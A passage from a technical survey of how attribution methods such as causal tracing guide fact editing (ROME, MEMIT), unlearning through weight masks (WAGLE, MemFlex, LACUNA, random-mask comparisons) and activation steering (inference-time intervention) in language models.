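Here Δ is the change to W, the columns of K₁ are the new keys, and each column of R is the difference between a target value and the current output. C₀ is the covariance estimate multiplied by a constant λ, which sets how much weight the old facts get.

In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT moves the output for (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). With C₀ ten times smaller, MEMIT moves it to about (0.09, 0.91). Meng and colleagues saw the same trade-off in GPT-J, where raising λ better preserved neighbouring facts and fluency but made the edits less likely to succeed.

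MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. Meng and colleagues traced GPT-J with and without severing the MLP blocks and kept the layers where severing made the largest difference. These were layers 3 to 8, counting from zero. For each fact, they then search for the activation at layer 8 that would produce the new answer, and work upwards from layer 3:

1. Change layer 3 so that it supplies one sixth of the required shift.
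2. Run the model again, because the new layer 3 alters the keys in the layers above it, and measure how much of the shift is still missing.
3. Change layer 4 to supply one fifth of what is missing, then layer 5 to supply a quarter, and so on until layer 8 has to supply all of the remainder.

If every layer delivers its share, each contributes an equal sixth. If one falls short, the next layers make up the difference.

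After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, the new answer was more probable than the true one on 98.9% of edited prompts and 88.6% of paraphrases. The true answer remained more probable on 73.7% of prompts about neighbouring subjects, down from 83.5% before editing. Fine-tuning matched MEMIT on the edited prompts but made the model's text badly repetitive. For small numbers of edits, ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases slightly better than MEMIT's, probably because ROME imposes an exact constraint.

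Meng and colleagues also tried editing five sets of layers, four in the region highlighted by tracing and one among late MLP blocks with low tracing effects. Using more layers helped, while the late set and edits to attention blocks did considerably worse. They take these results to confirm the causal analysis. The results show that tracing helped them avoid some poor places to edit, although a single late set is a limited comparison.

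### Testing the location fact by fact

ROME and MEMIT only need tracing to find layers that work well on average. The claim that tracing a particular fact finds the best layer for editing that fact is much stronger, and it is usually what people mean when they say that an editor should "find where the fact is stored". Tracing could find good layers on average even if individual traces were useless for choosing where to edit each fact.

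Hase and colleagues used the 652 GPT-J facts to test whether a fact should be edited at the layer where its tracing effect peaks. MEMIT edits layers 4 to 9, using their convention of counting from one. Many facts had their largest tracing effect outside this range, with clusters at layers 1–3 and 16–20. If a fact's own peak is the place to edit it, ROME should do worse on these facts at its default layer 6 and better elsewhere.

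They applied ROME to each fact at nine different layers and calculated three scores. The rewrite score is the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieves:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

An edit that raises "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.90. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score measures how little the new answer's probability moves for a similar subject:

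neighbourhood score = 1 − |p_after − p_before| / (0.5 + |p_before − 0.5|)

The denominator is the largest possible change from the starting probability, so a score of 1 means no change and 0 means the largest possible change. If the edit also raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.01 to 0.11 for another Seattle landmark, the score is 1 − 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.90. None of the three scores measures whether the model correctly infers other facts from the new one.

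At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. Facts with stronger traces at the edited layer were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite there. Hase and colleagues then used regression to predict the rewrite score across all layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation (R² = 0.947), the tracing effect alone for 1.6%, and the two together for 94.8%.

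ROME did almost equally well at every tested layer except the last one, where edits failed. Those failures probably account for most of the variation, so the figure of 0.947 is not evidence that editors must choose the layer carefully.

The layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in paraphrase scores, which left far more for tracing to explain. Adding the tracing effect raised the share explained to 30.3%. For neighbourhood scores, it raised the share from 1.1% to 1.5%. When Hase and colleagues averaged the three scores, the relationship with tracing was somewhat negative at most layers, so these small gains are no reason to edit where the tracing effect is strong.

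They also looked for facts with unusually clear traces. In 74 of the 652 cases, at most three layers besides the peak had at least half of the peak's effect. If any facts are stored in one place, these should be, but even for them, adding the tracing effect raised the R² only from 0.927 to 0.929. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and for a localization method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

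### Changing the edit to resemble the trace

Causal tracing recovers a true answer from a noisy prompt, while ROME installs a false one on a clean prompt. Perhaps the two fail to match because they concern different tasks, so Hase and colleagues altered the editing problem in four ways:

- *Tracing Reversal* trains the model to give, on the clean prompt, whatever answer it gave on the noisy one.
- *Fact Erasure* lowers the probability of the true answer, which makes it a small-scale form of unlearning.
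- *Fact Amplification* raises the probability of the true answer further.
- *Fact Forcing* raises the probability of the true answer on the noisy prompt.

Fact Forcing has no practical use, but it has the same input and goal as causal tracing. The experiments test ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of constrained fine-tuning on each problem. One kind of fine-tuning changes a single layer, and the other changes five neighbouring layers. The table gives the R² for predicting the rewrite score from the layer alone, and from the layer and the tracing effect together.

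| Editing problem | ROME | Fine-tuning, five layers |
|---|---|---|
| Original (install a false answer) | 0.947 → 0.948 | 0.775 → 0.777 |
| Tracing Reversal | 0.294 → 0.310 | 0.751 → 0.752 |
| Fact Erasure | 0.857 → 0.858 | 0.698 → 0.700 |
| Fact Amplification | 0.880 → 0.880 | 0.424 → 0.436 |
| Fact Forcing | 0.422 → 0.425 | 0.634 → 0.666 |

Tracing added next to nothing for erasure with any of the four methods. This is perhaps the most damaging result, because one would expect removing an old fact to depend on where it is stored, even if installing a new one might reasonably work anywhere.

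The clearest link is in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about three percentage points. Hase and colleagues attribute the link to the noisy input, because the choice of answer and the direction of the change made little difference in the other problems. Tracing does seem to contain some information about editing when the edit has to undo the damage done by that noise. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than following the trace.

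### Why ROME works anyway

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model adds at others. Facts build up gradually in the residual stream, and ROME's new value may be strong enough to outweigh contributions from five or ten other layers, before or after it. In their view, many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so.

They don't test this hypothesis, but it fits the way ROME chooses its value. ROME uses gradient descent to find a vector that will produce the new answer from the chosen layer, given what the later layers do. If the edit is moved to another layer, gradient descent can find a different vector that works from there. The trace shows how the original model carried the old answer, which places little restriction on this search. Similarly, in Wang and Veitch's truthfulness edits, the advantage of the selected heads shrank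 once the edits were optimised.

The override hypothesis is close to the conjecture in the original ROME paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, that any middle layer could hold any fact. That paper cites a 2021 study of the language model BERT as showing that exchanging layers has little effect. Hase and colleagues cite the same study as showing that arbitrary swaps do great damage, which makes it surprising that a fact could enter the residual stream at so many points. Both readings could be correct if swaps are mostly harmless between nearby layers but not between distant ones.

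Tracing did draw attention to MLP blocks and to the last subject token, where editing works better on average, and Hase and colleagues don't conclude that it was useless. They also found that the best layer to edit depends on the measure. Editing later layers was mostly better for preserving the model's general description of the subject, the opposite of the pattern for their other scores.

### Masked diffusion models

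*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) tests the claim about averages on a different kind of model. A masked diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks, called masks, and fills them in over several steps. Each position can draw on the text to its right as well as to its left. The paper studies two main examples, LLaDA and Dream, alongside conventional models of similar size.

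In both diffusion models, causal tracing picked out the usual location, the early-to-middle MLP blocks at the last subject token. The peaks were lower than in the conventional models, even for facts that both kinds of model predicted with similar confidence, so recall seems to be more spread out in diffusion models.

Park and Jo then adapted MEMIT, moved a window of four layers through each model, and measured edit success at each position. They ranked the windows by tracing effect and by edit success, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream.

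The 0.98 correlation is compatible with Hase and colleagues' near-zero correlations because the two studies compared different things. Park and Jo averaged over facts and then compared layers, using one set of facts for tracing and another for editing, while Hase and colleagues compared facts within a layer. The LLaDA result shows that averaged tracing can rank a model's layers very well, but it can't show whether the trace for a given fact is informative about that fact. Neighbouring windows also share three of their four layers, so the correlation rests on fewer independent comparisons than the number of windows suggests.

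Even the claim about averages can fail, as it did in Dream. Tracing effects fell after the early-to-middle layers, but edits kept working across a much broader range. Poor tracing is unlikely to explain this, because a gradient-based score and a test that switched off MLP blocks each had a correlation of 0.98 with tracing. The three methods gave similar results for where recall happens, but the success of edits didn't depend much on that location.

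The best token to edit can also differ from the one where tracing finds the largest effect. In DiffuGPT, a smaller diffusion model, the tracing effect was largest at the first token of the subject, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last token.

Choosing a good location also did not guarantee a good edit. In LLaDA, edits succeeded 92% of the time when the answer was one token long, but only 27% of the time when it was four tokens long. In LLaMA-3, the conventional model paired with it, the rate fell only from 98% to 89%. The adapted MEMIT searched for its new value with every answer position masked, but LLaDA fills in one position at a time, so the search never covered partly filled answers. In a controlled test, Park and Jo took edits that predicted every token correctly from a fully masked answer and revealed one correct token. At least one of the remaining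 predictions then became wrong in 33–53% of cases.

Their correction includes partly filled answers in the search for the new value and uses a longer search. It raised success on four-token answers from 27% to 73%, while the longer search alone reached only 39%. The edited layers and the weight-update formula stayed the same, so the improvement did not come from better localization.

### How editors choose layers now

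Park and Jo made the final choice of layers by editing 500 held-out facts at every possible window, rather than relying on tracing. They kept the window that did best on the original prompts and paraphrases. The best windows were layers 4–7 in both diffusion models, 1–4 in LLaMA-3 and 7–10 in Qwen2.5. Dream, one of the diffusion models, started from Qwen2.5's weights, so further training can apparently move the best window even when the architecture stays the same.

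*Moir* (2026), which presents a newer editing method, still uses tracing. It traces six models and, in each, edits the six neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. In Qwen3, the peak effect moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Anyone who relies on averaged traces to edit a model would therefore have to repeat them for each version of it.

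For individual facts, the layer where the trace peaks can change even when only the prompt's wording changes. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris with three prompts and found peaks at layers 16, 12 and 20. Two prompts about the Space Needle gave peaks at layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples, but they illustrate why a peak that depends on the wording can't determine where to edit the weights. The edit is made in one place and has to work for every wording.

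Some researchers have since looked for a better way than tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that confirmed the weak link between tracing and edit success in more models. It proposes choosing layers by gradients computed for both the old and the new answer, so the new answer at least affects the choice.

Choosing layers separately for each input has had mixed results so far. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares this method with using layers picked by causal tracing and with using the last three layers. The comparison uses Gemma3, a model that accepts images as well as text, and an editor with a trained network that computes the weight changes. Choosing layers for each input had the highest success rate, at 96.0%, compared with 95.2% for causal tracing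 and 94.8% for the last three layers. It scored lowest on a basic generalisation test, with 91.1% against 93.3% for tracing and 93.1% for the last three layers. On a harder generalisation test it scored highest, with 76.3% against 75.0% for tracing and 70.9% for the last three layers.

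## Changing only the weights that attribution selects

ROME and MEMIT use attribution to pick a layer and then calculate new weights for it. Attribution can also guide two simpler weight edits. An editor can permanently ablate the selected components, or train the model further while changing only the selected weights. The second is common in unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge, such as someone's phone number, from a trained model and keep the rest.

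### Ablating selected components

COAR scores predict how an output changes when an editor zeroes a group of components, so they are well suited to guiding this kind of edit. Shah and colleagues used them to build an editing method, COAR-EDIT. It needs a few target examples, on which the model's behaviour should change, and a few reference examples, on which it should stay the same.

1. Compute each component's COAR score on every target and reference example.
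2. For each component, compare the two sets of scores with a t-statistic.
3. Ablate the k components with the most extreme t-statistics.

The t-statistic is

τ = (μ_T − μ_R) / √(σ_T²/n_T + σ_R²/n_R)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the component's scores, n is the number of examples, and T and R stand for target and reference. A positive score means that the component supports the correct answer. To make a classifier forget a class, one ablates the components with the highest τ, and to correct its mistakes, those with the lowest.

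For example, suppose the targets are 20 photos of fences and the references are 50 other photos. Component A has an average score of 0.50 on the fences and 0.45 on the others, and component B has 0.30 and 0.05. If the standard deviations are 0.2 for the targets and 0.1 for the references, the denominator is about 0.047, which gives τ = 1.1 for A and 5.3 for B. COAR-EDIT would ablate B first. A matters more for recognising fences, but ablating it would do almost as much harm on the other photos.

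Shah and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. In the smallest edit, they ablated 3 of the 22,720 components of a ResNet-50 to correct its label for one photo from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen". Using a separate edit for each image, they could correct every misclassified image in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. These edits lowered overall accuracy by a median of at most 0.2%. The table lists four larger edits.

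| Aim | Components ablated | Accuracy on the target | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | 66% → 20% | Overall accuracy preserved |
| Help the worst-served group in a set of bird photos | 210 of 22,720 | 64% → 83% | Average accuracy preserved |
| Help the worst-served group in a set of celebrity photos | 26 of 22,720 | 47% → 85% | Overall accuracy down 5% |
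| Remove a backdoor | 25 of about 2,300 | 37% → 84% | Under 1% on normal images |

The backdoor was a blue square that Shah and colleagues had added to half of the aeroplane photos in the training data, which led the classifier to mistake other images with the square for aeroplanes. They found the 25 components using only ten pairs of images, with and without the square. In a fifth experiment, they edited CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can be misled by words written in the image. They chose the components using digitally added words, but the edit also worked on photos of objects with real written labels, raising accuracy from 54% to 86%.

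These are good results for so few components and no training, probably in part because the score and the edit involve the same operation. But all five experiments used image classifiers, and after the fence edit the model was still far more accurate on fences than the 0.1% expected from guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Shah and colleagues think ablation is probably not the most effective way to edit a model, and suggest using the same scores to guide fine-tuning.

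### Training through a mask

Gradient masking is the usual way to confine fine-tuning to selected weights. A normal training step subtracts a multiple of the gradient g from all the weights θ. A masked step is

θ ← θ − η(m ⊙ g)

where η is the learning rate, m is a list with a 1 for each selected weight and a 0 for each frozen one, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The frozen weights keep their old values exactly. That doesn't guarantee that other behaviour stays the same, because the selected weights may also take part in it.

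For unlearning, the gradient comes from two sets of examples, a forget set and a retain set. The simplest objective, gradient difference, raises the model's error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. A popular alternative for the forget set is negative preference optimization, or NPO. With p for the current probability of an unwanted answer and p₀ for its probability before unlearning, the loss is

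L = −(2/β) log sigmoid(−β log(p/p₀))

where β is a constant. Differentiating with respect to log p shows how hard each step pushes the answer down:

strength = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

The strength starts at 1. With β = 0.5, it falls to about 0.18 once the answer's probability has dropped to 1% of its original value. This decrease limits the damage from training on answers the model has already stopped giving.

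Any attribution score can supply the mask. One method, WAGLE, scores each weight θⱼ by

θⱼ · ∂L_f/∂θⱼ − (1/γ)(∂L_r/∂θⱼ)(∂L_f/∂θⱼ)

where L_f and L_r are the losses on the forget and retain sets and γ is a scaling factor. The first term has the same form as an attribution patching estimate of setting the weight to zero. The second term adjusts for interference with the retained data. Another method, MemFlex, selects parts of the model where the gradient for the forget set is large and points in a different direction from the gradient for the retain set. A third, DEL, finds the weights most critical for a given set of examples and fine-tunes only those, as *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* describes.

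### Output effects and the lookup step

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of choosing the mask in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They used CounterFact and a dataset of 1,567 athletes, each of whom plays basketball, baseball or American football. In different experiments, they edited the models to change the sport of 16 or 64 athletes, to change or erase the sport of every athlete who plays a given sport, and to change 16 or 64 CounterFact facts.

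Two of their masks came from causal tracing and attribution patching, which both score components by their effect on the final answer. A third contained the MLP blocks that seem to look up the fact, which later attention heads and MLP blocks then extract for the answer. To find the lookup blocks for athletes, Guo and colleagues trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's activations and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply, from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8.

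Probes weren't practical for CounterFact because its answers don't fall into a few categories, so Guo and colleagues first found the components that act directly on the answer's logit. They then patched the paths from earlier MLP blocks to those components and chose the blocks with the largest effect along these paths. This method scores the blocks by their effect on an intermediate step rather than their total effect on the output.

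The masks from causal tracing, attribution patching, fact lookup and a random choice of components all had the same number of weights. Other baselines updated all MLP blocks or the whole model. The table shows the results of erasing the sport of every basketball player. The first two columns give the share of players whose sport the model still got right, so lower is better.

| Weights updated | Training prompt | Multiple choice | Other athletes retained |
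|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% |
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% |

With attribution patching, the model never gave the right sport on the training prompt but still chose it in 77% of multiple-choice questions. Updating the whole model worked far better. The lookup mask worked better still and kept slightly more general knowledge, scoring 61.3% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against 59.5% for updating everything. In the task of giving individual athletes a new sport, the lookup mask beat the other masks by more than 40 percentage points on multiple-choice questions about the new answer. All the masks did about equally well on the training prompts in the editing tasks, so testing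 on those prompts alone would not have shown the difference.

Guo and colleagues explain this by what each mask lets training change. A component that turns "basketball" in the residual stream into the word "basketball" has a large effect on the output, so it gets a high score. Training can then stop the word from appearing by changing that component. But the sport remains in the residual stream, where other components can use it when the question takes another form. If the mask includes only the lookup blocks, training can't take this shortcut. Updating the whole model allows both the shortcut and changes to the lookup, which may be why it did better than the two masks chosen by effect on the output.

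Probes on the edited models provide the best support for this explanation. In early layers, probes could still decode the athletes' original sports with close to 100% accuracy after some of the edits guided by output effects. The original sports were least detectable after lookup edits.

The contents of the masks fit less well. For 16 CounterFact facts, the attribution patching mask covered 60% of the weights in the MLP blocks used for extraction and only 9% of those used for lookup. But the causal tracing mask covered 30% and 36%, which left plenty of lookup weights available to change. In a related experiment, Guo and colleagues used training to select which weights within each mask to switch off. With the causal tracing mask, this switched off similar shares of both groups, 0.15% of the extraction MLP weights and 0.13% of the lookup weights.

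Other work has found similar shortcuts. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) compared neurons' contributions before and after unlearning, and found that unlearning methods tend to create neurons that suppress the unwanted answer while the neurons that carry it stay intact. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports that unlearning worked poorly when it could change only the last two layers, even though gradients were large in the final layers. This suggests that a large gradient near the output is a poor reason to choose a weight.

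The lookup mask's advantage is less clear for resistance to recovery. After Guo and colleagues changed the sports of individual athletes, attempts to recover the original facts restored up to 63% of the lost accuracy in models edited with causal tracing masks, compared with about 20% for lookup masks. But random masks and unrestricted updates came close to the lookup mask on this test. On CounterFact, no more than 7% of the lost accuracy was recovered with any method, so the test couldn't distinguish between them.

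The random mask's result in the table also warrants some caution. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the lookup mask, the causal tracing mask and the whole model, but reused causal tracing's rate for the random components. The random mask leaves 95% of the answers in place, which may be due more to the learning rate than to the choice of weights.

### Random masks

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, found that selecting neurons at random worked at least as well as selecting them by attribution. They tried to make LLaMA3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B forget a tenth of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. In each run they used NPO to train the outgoing weights of 10% of the MLP neurons, chosen either at random or by one of three scores: WAGLE, MemFlex, or a simpler one based on how active each neuron is.

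A model that forgets more usually retains less, so comparing methods at an arbitrary stopping point would favour some over others. Lee and colleagues therefore blended the weights from before and after unlearning in different proportions, plotted retention against forgetting, and used the area under the curve as the score. In LLaMA3.1, random neurons scored 0.529, against 0.525 for WAGLE, 0.522 for activity and 0.491 for MemFlex. In OLMo2, random neurons scored 0.582, and the best of the other three, activity, scored 0.542. Random neurons also came first in both models on a second measure, how much the model had forgotten when its general performance had fallen to 95% of the original.

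Lee and colleagues had adapted WAGLE and MemFlex to score whole neurons, which neither method was designed for. To check whether this caused the poor results, they also ran WAGLE in its original form, which selects individual weights and updates 80% of them. It scored 0.532, and updating a random 80% of the weights scored 0.536.

*Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) later compared more methods, with much the same result. It tested ten ways of choosing about six million MLP weights, using a dataset derived from TOFU, and scored each by how much the model forgot minus the damage to everything else. Random selection had a higher average score than seven of the nine other methods under both NPO and its variant SimNPO. The seven included WAGLE, MemFlex and a selection based on activation patching.

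*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar result in image classifiers. It compared masks from SalUn, which selects weights by their gradients, with random masks of the same size. Neither kind had a consistent advantage at any of the four sizes tested. The paper suggests that the choice of mask matters little because the objective and the structure of the gradients already limit where an update can act. In Asiaee's LoRA experiments, the layers picked by patching also had no clear advantage over random ones.

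These results contradict those of Guo and colleagues less than they seem to. WAGLE, MemFlex and activation patching select weights by their effect on the output or the loss, and Guo and colleagues also found that selecting by effect on the output was no better than not selecting at all. Their successful mask came from a separate analysis of how the model looks up facts, and none of the later comparisons included a mask of that kind.

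### When the true location is known

Random masks might win only because existing scores choose the wrong weights. To test this, Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew where the unwanted knowledge had gone:

1. Fine-tune the whole model on the retain set.
2. Choose 10% of the MLP neurons at random and train the forget set into their outgoing weights only.
3. Unlearn the forget set by changing either those same weights or those of a different random 10%.

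The first option in step 3 is an oracle, a method that is given the true answer to the localization problem. Lee and colleagues compared it with the random option for four unlearning objectives in two models, with five random seeds each. The oracle had no reliable advantage on either of their measures, and all p-values were above 0.3. With NPO in LLaMA3.1, for instance, the random neurons averaged 0.625 and the oracle averaged 0.619.

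Perhaps the unlearning objectives were the problem, since they train only the model's final answers and don't specify what the selected weights should become. So Lee and colleagues tried a more direct objective, training the MLP outputs in every layer to match those of the model from step 1, which had never seen the forget set. Changing the wrong neurons reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the right ones. Changes to many different sets of weights seem able to bring a model to much the same state, as Hase and colleagues suspected for fact editing.

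Perfect localization did little to improve the trade-off between forgetting and retention in these models, with differences in the area score averaging 0.018 or less. The experiment covers only MLP blocks, and five seeds are too few to rule out a small benefit.

The testbed *LACUNA* gave a more favourable result. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) continued training OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 synthetic people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own mask, a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. The input embeddings, normalisation layers and last two transformer layers were not eligible. Text about a person could change only the weights in their group's mask, while ordinary text could change any weight.

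Three groups then formed the forget set and three the retain set. After each unlearning method had run, Boglioni and colleagues measured its precision, which is the probability that a random weight from the forget masks shows more sign of having been targeted than a random weight from outside them. A method that changes weights indiscriminately scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. They measured how strongly a method targeted a weight in several ways, such as by the size of the change or whether it reversed the earlier training, and used whichever measure gave that method the highest precision.

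None of the three existing methods did much better than chance. AlphaEdit (a descendant of ROME and MEMIT) and MemFlex scored 0.500 or 0.501 in every test. SimNPO, which updates the model without a mask, scored between 0.512 and 0.516. An oracle that applied gradient difference only to the weights in the forget masks scored between 0.910 and 0.915. The table shows the results for email addresses in the 7B model.

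| Method | Precision | Forgotten answers still matched | Probability of retained answers | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | 1.5% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | 0.0% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | 100.0% | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.911 | 1.6% | 99.9% | −1.5 |

The second column gives the share of tokens in the forgotten addresses that the model still got right. Only the oracle did well in every column. MemFlex forgot just as much, but the probability of the retained answers fell to almost zero, even though they usually still ranked first. SimNPO kept the retained answers but lost a lot of general knowledge. But the oracle wasn't always the best at forgetting. For phone numbers in the same model, 11.0% of tokens still matched with the oracle, compared with 1.1% for SimNPO.

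Boglioni and colleagues also measured how many of the 100 forgotten profiles they could make resurface. For email addresses, the fewest resurfaced with the oracle, somewhat more with SimNPO, and many with MemFlex and AlphaEdit. For phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO was as resistant as the oracle. MemFlex had one unexplained success, with no phone numbers resurfacing in the 7B model. High precision therefore accompanied good robustness, but SimNPO was sometimes equally robust with precision barely above chance.

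### Why the two oracles disagree

Lee and colleagues' oracle was no better than a random choice of weights, while Boglioni and colleagues' oracle beat three established methods. The difference may come partly from what each was compared with. Lee and colleagues kept the unlearning objective the same and changed only which weights were selected. Boglioni and colleagues compared gradient difference inside the true masks with methods that use other objectives. They don't report a run of gradient difference with a random mask of the same size, so it is hard to know how much of the oracle's success came from having the right weights.

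The two experiments also stored the retained data differently. In Lee and colleagues' models, the retain set had already trained every weight, including those that later received the forget set, so changing only those weights could still damage retained knowledge. In LACUNA, the retained people had their own masks, so the oracle never changed the weights that held their details, whereas a random mask would have changed some of them. This could give the oracle an advantage that it wouldn't have in Lee and colleagues' setup, but confirming this would require a direct comparison.

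The low precision of existing methods may partly reflect the test's design. Boglioni and colleagues chose the individual weights in each mask at random, so every large matrix among the eligible weights has about the same share of masked weights. AlphaEdit and MemFlex choose whole layers or modules, and choosing different ones could not have raised their precision much. Their precision was no better within the modules they edited, so they did miss the right weights. But ordinary facts may well be concentrated in particular layers, and the test can't show whether these methods would find those layers.

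Poor localization is therefore only part of the problem. Masks chosen by existing scores often perform worse than random ones, but Lee and colleagues gained no advantage even from using the true location. Confining a change to the weights that store the target knowledge seems to help when other knowledge is stored elsewhere, and the results of Guo and colleagues suggest that a mask can also help by ruling out a shortcut.

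### Choosing weights by the effect of the update

If the place where knowledge is stored isn't necessarily the best place to change it, an editor could score weights by what the planned training step would do to them. Qian and colleagues propose a score of this kind. Let u be the direction of the first unlearning step and ∇ℓ the gradient of some test loss. For a small group of weights, the predicted effect of the step on that loss is

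e = −∇ℓ · u

with both vectors restricted to the group. They calculate e for four kinds of text and combine the results:

score = (e_forget − max(e_retain, e_protected, 0)) / (|e_neutral| + ε)

A positive e_forget predicts useful forgetting, while a positive e_retain or e_protected predicts damage. Dividing by the effect on neutral text lowers the score of weights whose change would affect everything, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. For example, a group with effects of 0.8 on the forget set, 0.2 on the retain set, 0.1 on protected text and 0.3 on neutral text scores about 2. If its effect on the retain set were 0.7, it would score about 0.3.

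Which weights score best on this measure depends heavily on the objective. When Qian and colleagues selected the same number of weights for NPO and for SimNPO, only about 14% of the weights selected for either objective were selected for both. A single map of where knowledge is stored couldn't have produced both selections.

They also trained each of 36 synthetic facts into one of two known places in Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own weights or an added LoRA matrix. A localization score identified the right place very accurately, with an AUROC of 0.981 (the same measure as LACUNA's precision). Yet changing the place that stored the fact worked better for only 17 of the 36, while changing the LoRA matrix worked better for 35, wherever the fact was stored. If the facts were split evenly between the two places, LoRA would match the storage location about half the time even if it were almost always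 the better place to change, so the figure of 17 mostly reflects the strength of LoRA. The test is a clear but narrow example of how the kind of update can matter more than the location.

The new score has brought only modest gains. On the TOFU-based dataset, Qian and colleagues combined it with a step that sometimes revises the selection late in training. The combination beat random selection by 0.005 under NPO and 0.007 under SimNPO, while it beat WAGLE by 0.136 and 0.298. On LACUNA's 7B model, it beat three other methods under each objective, averaging 6.19 against 5.35–5.76 for NPO and 1.78 against 1.21–1.27 for SimNPO. With gradient difference, however, a selection based on causal effects was ahead by 7.1 points on average, mostly because of the results for birth cities.

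### Data stored in the ordinary way

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight, so there may be no small set of weights that holds one person's details and little else. The LACUNA oracle shows that removal can work well when someone has kept the data apart from the start, but it doesn't show that a better attribution method would find an equally clean set of weights in a normal model. Confining the data with masks also made the models memorise fewer details, and too few to be useful when each mask covered only 1% or 2% of the weights.

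How much the unwanted and retained knowledge share the same parts of the model may matter more than how precisely either can be located. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) trained a series of models that varied in how separate the two kinds of knowledge were. For the same amount of forgetting, the most entangled model lost about four times as much retained performance as the most separated ones with two unlearning methods, and about 1.3 times as much with a third method. The different training procedures may also have changed other properties of the models, so separation may not account for all of the difference.

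Boglioni and colleagues accept that memories in ordinary models may not be very localized. For sensitive data, they suggest training the model to store what it memorizes in particular weights or modules, so that nobody has to search for it afterwards.

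## Using attribution to choose where and in which direction to steer

A badly chosen steering location does no lasting harm, and trying another takes only a few more runs of the model, so trial and error is a serious alternative to attribution. Adding αv to an activation involves four choices: the site (a layer, head or feature), the tokens at which to intervene, the direction v and the dose α. Researchers make some of these choices by attribution, some by habit and others by a sweep, which means trying many values and keeping the best. The table compares three common methods.

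| Choice | Inference-time intervention | Difference of means in the residual stream | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Attribution: the heads with the most accurate probes | Sweep over layers | Habit: a layer for which someone has trained an SAE |
| Tokens | Habit: every generated token | Habit: usually every token after the prompt | Habit |
| Direction | Difference of means | Difference of means | Attribution: choose a feature and use its direction |
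| Dose | Sweep | Sweep | Sweep |

### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make LLaMA-7B answer more truthfully on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Their method, often shortened to ITI, works as follows:

1. Join each question to several true and false answers, which gives 5,918 pairs. Run the model on each pair and save the output of every attention head at the last token.
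2. For each head, train a linear probe to separate true answers from false ones on four fifths of the pairs, and measure its accuracy on the rest.
3. Keep the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.
4. For each of these heads, subtract the average activation on false answers from the average on true answers. Scale the result to length one to get the direction θ, and measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ.
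5. While the model writes an answer, add ασθ to the head's output at every new token.

The best probe was 83.3% accurate, while many others did no better than guessing. Suppose a head has only two dimensions, and its average activation is (0.5, 0.1) on true answers and (0.1, −0.2) on false ones. The difference is (0.4, 0.3), and dividing it by its length, 0.5, gives θ = (0.8, 0.6). If σ is 0.2 and α is 15, the method adds 15 × 0.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.4, 1.8), which is six times as long as the difference between the averages. Li and colleagues used α = 15 in their main experiments, so the intervention makes a large change to each of the few heads it affects.

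They chose the steering strength and the number of attention heads by testing a range of values on about a tenth of the questions. Their main score multiplies the share of answers that are truthful by the share that are informative, because a model could otherwise get full marks by always answering "I have no comment". As the steering strength increased, the score rose and then fell. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, ITI raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1%.

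Other experiments on LLaMA-7B show how much the choice of attention heads and the choice of direction each contributed. The steering strength was chosen separately for each row of results.

| Heads steered | Direction | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30.5% |
| Selected heads | Random | 31.2% |
| Selected heads | The probe's weights | 34.8% |
| Selected heads | Difference of means | 42.3% |
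| All heads | Difference of means | 35.4% |

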